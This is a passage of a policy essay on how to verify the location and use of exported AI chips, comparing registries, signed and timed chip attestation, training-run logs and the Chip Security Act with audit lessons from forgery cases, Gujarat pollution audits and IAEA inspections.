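The simplest proposal is to ask buyers for more information. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that NVIDIA now requires neoclouds, which buy its chips and rent them out, to provide lists of their customers and how much computing each one needs. NVIDIA declined to comment on the report.

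Prosecutors accuse Company-1 of supplying false paperwork, so requiring more paperwork would not have stopped it. Comparing the papers with facts the buyer could not easily fake, such as electricity demand, would help. If a server with eight GPUs costs $400,000 and draws 12 kilowatts, $2.5 billion would have bought Company-1 6,250 servers containing 50,000 GPUs. Running them all would take 75 megawatts before cooling, about the average demand of 60,000 American homes. Few buildings can supply that much power, and the landlord and the electricity company would both know if a customer had asked for it.

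Chang allegedly helped to produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. Someone could have checked a lease by calling the landlord named on it, as TAP checked a release certificate by asking Safran. The warehouse was also suspicious because AI chips lose value quickly, so a real cloud company has little reason to leave thousands of them in boxes.

### Chip registries

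A chip registry is a list of every advanced chip, with its current owner and location. The manufacturer makes the first entry at the factory, and each later owner reports a sale or a move. In 2023 Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed combining a registry with random inspections in a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Random inspection is cheap because a small sample can reveal a large diversion. If 1% of registered chips are missing, the chance that 300 random checks all land on chips that are present is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The total number of chips hardly matters. However, this assumes that an inspector who is sent to a missing chip will notice that it is missing. Let s be the share of chips that are missing, d the chance that a check on a missing chip exposes it, and n the number of checks. The chance of finding nothing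 is then

(1 − s × d)ⁿ

| Chance that a check exposes a missing chip | Chance that 300 checks find nothing, if 1% are missing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 0% | 100% |

An inspector who only reads a sticker will not detect a well-made replica, and more inspections do not help. The replicas did not work, so switching one on would have exposed it.

A registry would still have had some uses. If a customer in China had sent a broken server for repair, its serial number would have matched one supposedly in a warehouse in Southeast Asia. If police had seized a smuggled server, investigators could have used the registry to find its last honest owner and everything else the next buyer had acquired.

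### A key inside the chip

Remote attestation would give an inspector evidence that is harder to copy than a sticker. NVIDIA puts a private key into its recent data-centre GPUs and keeps certificates for them, so a GPU can sign a random number from the inspector, who can then verify the signature. The key never leaves the chip, and a replica without a working GPU could not produce a signature.

NVIDIA has built this check into Fleet Intelligence, its free software for monitoring GPUs. According to Converge Digest, the software supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but the signed identity check works only on the last two. Of the three restricted GPUs named in the indictment, the H100 and H200 are Hopper chips and the B200 is a Blackwell chip. The current software could therefore have monitored many of the servers at issue without being able to get from them the signed proof of identity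 that a replica can't produce.

The key identifies a GPU, not the server around it. An inspector can tell which GPUs belong in which server only if the server's manufacturer records the pairing at the factory and updates the record after repairs. Apple keeps a similar record of which sensor belongs with which security chip in its phones.

A correct signature shows that the genuine chip exists and works, and that the checker can reach it. If the chip can communicate over the internet, it could be almost anywhere.

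### Timing the reply

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. In 2024 Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed using this to locate AI chips. A trusted server notes the time, sends the chip a random number, and notes the time again when the signed answer arrives. The signal has had to go there and back, which gives

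distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. A signal has to reach the chip and return, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

| Round-trip time | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|
| 0.2 milliseconds | 30 km |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km |
| 4 milliseconds | 600 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km |
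| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km |

The limit is useful even when it is loose. If the trusted server is in Singapore, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, or in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600. The chip might be in Singapore, Malaysia or much of Indonesia, but an export officer may only need to know that it isn't in China.

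Timing a chip's signed reply overestimates its distance, even when its reported location is true. Light in a glass fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. If the cable from Singapore to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur is 400 kilometres long, the signal takes 4 milliseconds to go there and back. If signing takes 2 more, the checker measures 6 milliseconds and can conclude only that the chip is within 900 kilometres, when it is about 300 kilometres away in a straight line.

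These errors all make a chip seem farther away than it is. An owner can delay an answer but can't make a genuine one arrive sooner than light allows. The method may therefore fail to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it should not place a distant chip nearby as long as the chip's key is secret and the trusted server's clock is right. Using several servers narrows the chip's possible location further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

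Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that checking a chip's location by timing signals to a trusted server is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal makes a round trip over that distance in about a fifth of a millisecond, so the server would have to be very close to the chip. Even then, the check could not reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres.

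Company-1's replicas would have failed a timed check because they had no key. The real servers would also have failed it if they were in China, unless they were close to a trusted server. The check would have revealed a problem within days of a shipment, whereas the Commerce Department's inspection came about seven months after the $510 million of servers had left.

### NVIDIA's software

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that data-centre operators could choose whether to install NVIDIA's location software when the company first described it. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it was expanding its export compliance programme. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software and will continue to send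 people to check chips at customers' sites. Operators already use the software on more than 100,000 GPUs.

The software estimates a chip's location from data that the server reports about itself and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA has not said when the new requirement takes effect, which chips it covers, or what will happen to a neocloud that refuses. For context on the figure of 100,000 GPUs, Company-1 alone bought half that number, by the rough arithmetic above.

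### Who wants tracking, and the Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the draft would accept any of three ways to track chips: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, or timed signals from the chips. If the Commerce Department accepted attestations, a buyer like Company-1 could comply by signing another false statement. The result of an inspection would depend on whether the inspectors switched the servers on.

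The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and AMD among others, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls that NVIDIA's technical staff told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account. NVIDIA's decision to require its own location software supports Foster on the point that some form of tracking is feasible, but it does not show that the method would work on every chip or against an owner who wanted to defeat it.

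Opponents also worry about lost exports. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis argued in a letter to congressional leaders that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), relaying an NBC report, adds that the three companies develop location technology and would benefit from the law, as their letter acknowledged.

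Some honest buyers think tracking is worth the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would install NVIDIA's software if that helped its customers get approval. He also complained that customers who had already passed background checks now face more rules.

The bill gained support on 3 December 2026, when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shortly afterwards the committee questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled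 with our chips in it." He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the export rules.

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the Chip Security Act is one of a group of three bills and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. The act was not law as of 4 December, because Congress had not published or passed the defence bill. Faisal says the act tells the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which would leave the department to decide how strong the checks should be.

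### Records of training runs from chip logs

A government might also want to know what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether anyone was breaking agreed rules on training large models. It has three parts:

1. Each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
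2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove which run the snapshots came from.
3. Governments monitor the supply of chips so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked ones.

The second part uses proofs of training, which researchers were already exploring. A checker repeats parts of a training run from saved snapshots of the weights. A snapshot can be stored as a hash, which reveals nothing about the model until the developer produces the matching weights.

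Shavit's scheme requires chip owners to explain which training run produced any snapshot an inspector finds, and an owner who cannot do so comes under suspicion. Omissions are easier to detect than in most provenance records, because a developer who leaves a run out of its declaration still has chips that recorded it.

Sampling works here much as it does for a registry. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips spend 30 days on an undeclared run, and each chip saves a snapshot at random times, on average once every 30 days. About 63% of the chips in the run will have saved at least one snapshot of it. Inspectors who examine 300 random chips would miss the run about 15% of the time, and they would need to examine about 475 to cut that to 5%. More frequent snapshots would reduce the number of chips to examine, but each snapshot slightly slows the chip's work.

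An inspector who asked for a server's log would have exposed the warehouse at once, because a replica has none. But the real servers would have been in China, recording training runs that no American inspector could examine. Inspectors can use logs only if they know which chips exist and can reach them, so the log depends on the registry.

Nobody has publicly deployed Shavit's whole scheme, but researchers have built pieces that could support it. In 2025, Marcin Spoczynski, Marcela Melara and Sebastian Szyller of Intel described Atlas, a system that uses secure hardware and a transparency log to record the stages a model passes through. The same year, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues demonstrated "attestable audits", in which protected hardware runs a test on a model and signs the result, so the developer doesn't have to show the auditor the weights. Both systems record only work that the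 developer chooses to submit, so neither can find an undeclared training run.

Fleet Intelligence collects data on many more chips. It measures power, temperature and network traffic, among other things, according to Converge Digest. These measurements might suggest that thousands of chips are working on one large job, since training keeps many chips busy and in constant communication. They do not identify the model or its training data, which a snapshot linked to a training record could do.

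*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways governments could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. Combining these approaches is sensible because the footage and messages in the Supermicro case came from neither the chips nor the stock records.

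The proposals differ in what they finally rely on, which determines how each would have fared at Company-1's warehouse:

| Record or check | Trust anchor | Result with the replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and customer records | The buyer's word, unless somebody asks a landlord or power company | The orders look real, because they were |
| Registry with a check of stickers | The sticker | The replicas match the list |
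| Signed answer from the GPU | NVIDIA's certificates for its chips | No answer |
| Signed and timed answer | NVIDIA's certificates and the trusted servers' clocks | No answer, and the real chips appear too far away |
| Training log | The chip's firmware and the registry | No log to examine |

### Owners who refuse, chips outside the system, and remote rental

Location software needs the owner's cooperation. Converge Digest notes that NVIDIA's program only reads information from the owner's machine and has published source code that customers can inspect. These choices should reassure honest owners, but an owner who can install the program can also remove it. NVIDIA can then refuse to sell that customer more chips, which is a serious threat to a growing cloud company but not to a front company that already has the chips it wants.

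Some owners would object to any tracking. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls to build tracking into exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. Governments friendlier to the United States might also hesitate to let an American company and its regulators see where their computers are.

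A checker must therefore decide how to interpret a chip's failure to answer. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chips are in the wrong country and never answer, and that on any given day 3% of the others are also silent because of repairs or network faults. Then 3,970 chips are silent, and 25% of them are diverted. If the checker waits a month, and by then only 0.2% of the honest chips are still silent, 1,198 silent chips remain and 83% of them are diverted. A month of silence is thus much stronger evidence of diversion than a day of silence, but only for chips that had been answering before.

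The system gives no such warning about a chip that never joined it. NVIDIA had sold many GPUs before it introduced Fleet Intelligence, and smugglers had already taken some of them to China. Hopper chips cannot produce a signed response through Fleet Intelligence, and chips from other manufacturers would need their own system. Chips are best enrolled at the factory, because a company that intends to divert them will not volunteer them after buying them.

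Researchers have documented physical weaknesses in the type of secure hardware these checks depend on, so a signed answer is weaker evidence when a determined, well-equipped owner has the chip.

The location check also cannot show who is using a chip, as Voltgrid News notes. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia and use them over the internet, and the timed answers will correctly confirm that the chips are where the records place them.

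The Commerce Department addressed remote use in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Faisal, an overseas data centre needs an American licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China. If those points are the department's usual measure, the limit equals about 760 H200 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

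Enforcing the rule depends on knowing who the customers are. A neocloud can give NVIDIA a complete and honest customer list that includes a company in Singapore, and that company may be passing its computing time to somebody else. Supermicro also knew the name of its customer, Company-1, which according to Gerut had become one of Supermicro's 15 largest buyers by the time of the indictment.

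## Audit practices that caught false records, and those that did not

Supermicro audited Company-1's warehouse, which prosecutors say the smugglers had filled with replicas. The table lists that audit with ten other cases, roughly in order of how long the false record lasted.

| Case | Part falsified | Who relied on it | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beltracchi's paintings | First entry: two invented collections | Auction houses, dealers, collectors | At least 13 years | A pigment test, then a study of the labels |
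| Gilgamesh tablet (prosecutors' account) | First entry: a letter about a 1981 auction | Later owners, an auction house, Hobby Lobby | About 12 years | A federal investigation |
| Drewe's archives | Store: planted photographs and catalogues | Experts, auction houses, buyers | Up to 9 years | Specialists' doubts, missing originals, a duplicate catalogue |
| AOG Technics | Issuer: certificates in Safran's name | Airlines, repair shops | About 4½ years | A customer's question to Safran |
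| Getty kouros | Issuer: forged letters | The museum | Several years | A postal code and a bank account that did not yet exist |
| Symantec | Issuer: certificates without proper checks | Browsers and their users | From 4 days to several years | Public logs |
| Replica servers (prosecutors' account) | Binding: serial-number stickers | Supermicro's auditors | At least 4 months | Camera footage and messages |
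| VeriSign, 2001 | Issuer: deceived by an applicant | Windows users | Up to 2 months | VeriSign's own discovery |
| DigiNotar | Issuer: an intruder used its systems | Browsers, mostly in Iran | 49 days | An extra check in Chrome |
| Nikon Z6 III | Issuer: the camera signed unverified pictures | Nobody, as far as is known | 8 days | A photographer's own test |
| Crowley's statuettes | Issuer: invoices in a dealer's name | Nobody, as Sotheby's grew suspicious | Caught before a sale | A typeface and a printing method |

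No auditor on a scheduled visit exposed any of these records, and DigiNotar had passed its audits before the intruder got in. But the table probably makes auditors look worse than they are, because a false record that a routine audit catches in its first month seldom reaches a court or a newspaper. To learn how reliable auditors are, someone has to measure the same thing soon after the auditor did and compare the results, as four economists did in India.

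### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the smoke and waste water, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false readings, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

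*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, then roughly $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At such low prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

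1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, not from the plant.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the colleges arrived unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

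Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system and found that auditors there had been filing false reports. The auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit for particulates (the soot and dust in smoke), and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit.

The colleges' readings did not cluster just below the limit. They would have if plants had spent exactly enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet, so neither of these innocent explanations accounts for the clustering in the other readings.

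| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings in the band just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors still shaded some figures, since they put far more readings in the band than the colleges did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

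About six months after the last audits, emissions at plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The summary mentions both air and water, but the paper found a clear fall only in water pollution. The size of the effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

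Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where readings were slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they were over ten times the limit. Accurate records changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

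Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Auditors whose readings the colleges had recently repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they expected checks there too.

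Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the regulator nor the auditor has a choice. India's national rules of 2025 are less strict. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that plants may hire their own auditors, and that the rules forbid financial ties between plants and auditors but leave the method of payment to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* interprets the possible random allocation of auditors as acknowledging the Gujarat evidence, but warns that independence "must be engineered, not assumed".

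Certificate authorities also hire their own auditors, though nobody has shown that DigiNotar's auditors slanted their reports. Pollution is easier to check than security because a second team can take the same reading ten days later, while an auditor's opinion on whether a company's procedures are adequate is much harder to repeat. This is a reason for audits of AI companies to include some things that a second team can measure, such as whether the chips on a list respond when a checker contacts them.

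### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have handled. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. External audits uncovered 2%, although 83% of the organisations had outside auditors examining their accounts. External audits therefore uncovered at most about 2.4% of the known frauds at organisations that had them.

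Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers, suppliers and other outsiders about a third. The cases in the table are similar. An airline mentioned a part to its maker, a Gmail user posted a question on a forum, and an archivist noticed that too many paintings had the same history.

ACFE's sample limits what anyone can conclude from these shares. Between July and September 2025, ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had completed since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and could use fewer than a quarter. The sample excludes undiscovered frauds and cases in which the investigator could not identify the culprit. The survey also concerns insiders who cheated their employers, whereas Drewe, Beltracchi and Zamora deceived outside organisations.

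The gap between what internal and external audits found may also partly reflect who answered the survey, since 22% of respondents were internal auditors and only 2% were external auditors. The main purpose of an external audit is to test whether a company's accounts are fair overall, not to find theft. It may also discourage frauds, which then never appear in anyone's figures. The survey supports the narrower claim that when a fraud did come to light, the yearly audit rarely revealed it.

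Surprise audits look better. In organisations that carried them out, the typical fraud lasted 8 months and cost $74,000, compared with 16 months and $149,000 in organisations that didn't. These are correlations, and surprise audits were much more common in organisations with at least 100 staff (52%) than in smaller ones (16%). Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the typical loss varied little with size, but companies that carry out surprise audits may also be better run in other ways.

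A tip also has to reach someone who will act on it. ACFE found that whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often went first to their direct supervisor. Jennifer Booth at the Tate took her suspicions to her superiors, and nothing happened. A company that relies on staff to report missing chips or altered training records therefore needs a channel that bypasses the managers who run the operation.

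### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Like export officers looking for AI chips, its inspectors deal with owners who might move something valuable and leave a convincing false record.

IAEA safeguards are based on material accountancy. A country declares what nuclear material it has and where. IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares the inspector's work to a bank audit. Inspectors check a facility's books against the country's reports, then confirm that the material is there. They count and weigh items and use radiation detectors, which respond to a container's contents regardless of its label. Sometimes they also send a small sample to a laboratory for a very accurate measurement that destroys the sample.

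In 2024 IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field activities at more than 1,300 sites, according to the agency, or a little over two per site. Between visits the agency relies on cameras, and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or touched a piece of equipment. In 2021 its inspectors, a core group of about 275 people, verified about 27,900 seals, by its own count. An intact seal means that an earlier measurement still holds, so the inspector need not repeat it. But if nobody measured the container properly before it was sealed, the seal preserves the mistake, just as a transparency log preserves a record that was false when it was entered.

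Visits at short notice leave an owner little time to put things right, but some visits come with more notice. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a teaching site, argues that nuclear inspections are hardly a surprise, because the standard agreement requires the International Atomic Energy Agency to give at least 24 hours' notice of some routine visits and a week's notice of others. Georgia Tech notes that the agency can also arrive without warning. A week's notice is less useful to a cheat when inspectors take environmental samples, because traces of enriched uranium or plutonium are hard to clean away.

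| Element | What it guards against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked by measurement | Missing material, or dummies in its place | Material the country never declared |
| Seals and cameras | Removal or swapping between visits | A false measurement before sealing |
| Short-notice and unannounced visits | Material borrowed from elsewhere for the inspection | Anything at a site inspectors can't enter |
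| Environmental samples | Undeclared work at a site inspectors visit | Undeclared work somewhere else |

For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 countries remained in peaceful activities. For another 92 countries with full safeguards agreements, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Most reports on AI chips would also support only the weaker conclusion. Checking a registry can show that the listed chips are where they should be, but showing that there are no others takes much wider access.

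### Asking the named issuer

Five practices did most to expose false records in these cases and studies. The easiest is to ask the organisation named on a record whether it made the record, without going through the seller. TAP reached Safran through engineers it was already talking to about another matter. The Museum of the Bible could ask only the auction house that had sold the tablet, and the auction house repeated the false story. DigiNotar's server was also a poor source, because it reported certificates as valid when the company had no record of issuing them.

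A developer that signs its models through Sigstore can easily check its own signatures, because they are in a public log. A Pixel photograph is harder to check, since Google could confirm the picture's certificate but apparently not which phone took it.

Buyers would not need to telephone a manufacturer about every £35 part to detect a forger. Investigators found 197 false certificates on Zamora's devices, covering more than 60,000 parts. If buyers had together checked a random 1% of all certificates with the named makers, the chance of missing all 197 would have been 0.99 to the power of 197, or about 14%. At 5%, it would have been less than one in 10,000. These calculations assume that every false certificate reached at least one buyer, that makers reply, and that somebody warns the rest of the industry, as regulators did about AOG.

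Manufacturers may also not want to reveal whom they supply, but answering yes or no to "Did you issue this certificate, with this number, for this part?" reveals very little to someone who already has the certificate.

### Examining the object apart from its papers

A pigment test showed that the Campendonk was a forgery, and switching on one of Company-1's replicas would have exposed it as a fake. Physical examination works best if the examiner has not seen the provenance records, since at least one expert who doubted a forged Nicholson changed his mind after reading its provenance.

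Among AI schemes for chips, NVIDIA's signed identity check comes closest to examining the object itself, but it covers only Blackwell and later models. An inspector can still test an older server by starting it and giving it a calculation to do. Anyone can compare published model weights with those of other models, as HonestAGI did with Pangu and Qwen, although that comparison was inconclusive. A signature on the weights provides no such check. For photographs, Google's watermark detector examines the picture, but it detects only Google's watermark and makes mistakes.

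The Dickinson gallery said in its defence that nobody can chemically test every painting. The same limit applies to AI, but a small sample is often enough to detect large-scale fraud. The Gujarat researchers repeated only one reading in five, and the auditors could not predict which. If half of the servers in a warehouse were replicas, an inspector who switched on five at random would miss the fraud about once in 32 visits.

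Secrecy is a more serious problem, because the developers of the most capable models will not hand their weights to an examiner. Schnabl and colleagues showed with their attestable audits that protected hardware can run a test and release only the result, though this requires trusting the chipmaker's key. Outsiders also need to know how a test works to judge whether it is sound, but publishing the details can help forgers, as when Beltracchi learned from scientific reports which of his paints had given him away. Publishing a test's error rate and keeping some of its details private would be a reasonable compromise. Apple keeps its fraud check secret, and would be easier to believe if it let outsiders measure how often the check is wrong.

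### Keeping copies out of the seller's reach

The National Art Library found Drewe's swapped catalogue because it owned a second copy he did not know about. DigiNotar's logs were no use as a second copy because they were stored on servers the intruder controlled. Two records are better than one only if the person who might falsify the first can't get at the other. The IAEA compares two sets of books, but both come from the same country, whose government could make them agree, so inspectors also need their own measurements.

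Sigstore's public log keeps an independent copy of the signing record for signed models, but there is no equivalent public log for camera and phone certificates. AIBoMGen's inventories would be stronger if the platform also sent each one to an outside log, because someone who stole its signing key could then not replace an inventory unnoticed.

The log adds little overhead, because its proofs are short and hashing takes little time compared with training. The log also doesn't expose a company's secrets, since it holds hashes rather than the weights.

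Publishing hashes would not hide the serial numbers in a chip registry. Serial numbers are short and follow a pattern, so someone could hash every possible number and compare the results with the published list. A registry of who holds which chips therefore has to be kept confidential by a body that the chip owners don't control. The IAEA already holds confidential declarations from governments on this basis.

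### No privileges for donors and sellers

After Drewe's £20,000 gift to the Tate, Beth Houghton concluded that archives must treat donors like any other reader. The Gujarat plants had a larger privilege than Drewe because they chose and paid their own auditors, and the experiment shows how much difference removing that privilege made.

AI attestation schemes are weakest on the independence of the checker. C2PA's first applicants vouched for themselves, Google certifies its own phones, and the draft Chip Security Act would have accepted attestations from the companies it was meant to police. NVIDIA sells the chips whose location it will now check, so it has a commercial reason to be slow to suspect a large customer. None of this is evidence that anyone has cheated, but there was also no public evidence against Gujarat's auditors until the colleges took their own readings.

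Independent auditors cost more. The Gujarat fee was almost double what plants said they had been paying, largely because it covered work that auditors had been skipping. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own spending on pollution control, and brought benefits of about $7,300. An AI scheme could fund its audits with a levy on every company that wants certification, so that no auditor depends on one client.

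Developers have some grounds to object to giving a randomly chosen outsider access to their systems, because few people are qualified to audit a large training run and learning how one company works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings, where an auditor has to learn a client's books. Random choice can work with a short list of candidates. If a regulator vets five firms, binds them to confidentiality and draws one by lot, the developer still can't choose the most lenient.

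### Visiting unannounced

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, even under the new system, so a plant could run its filters harder on the day of the audit, as Duflo and colleagues point out. The colleges visited without warning. At Company-1's warehouse, surveillance cameras recorded people changing labels before the December inspection, so the group evidently had enough time to prepare.

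Remote attestation has surprise checks built in at almost no cost, because a checker can challenge a chip at any time. Cameras get no comparable check after they go on sale. C2PA assesses a product's design before approving it, but a flaw like Nikon's can arrive with a later firmware update. The equivalent of a surprise visit would be to buy approved cameras from ordinary shops and try to make them sign false pictures. Adam Horshack did this to Nikon on his own initiative, and C2PA could have it done regularly for the price of the cameras and the testers' time.

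Chip inspectors only need to choose some servers and read the identity of the GPUs inside. They don't need to see customers' confidential work, which data centre owners will object to showing strangers. A day's notice, which the IAEA gives for some visits, would be acceptable if inspectors also test the machines. An owner couldn't bring thousands of servers back from another country in a day, but could easily relabel replicas already on the shelves.

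Some owners will refuse inspections, and a government can refuse on behalf of every site in its territory. In February 2026 the IAEA stopped all its field verification in Iran, according to a statement to its board (IAEA, 2026), so its inspectors could no longer check Iran's declarations in person. An exporter of AI chips has more leverage than the IAEA, but only before the chips ship. An export licence should therefore require the buyer to agree in advance to unannounced inspections, and the buyer's government to admit the inspectors.
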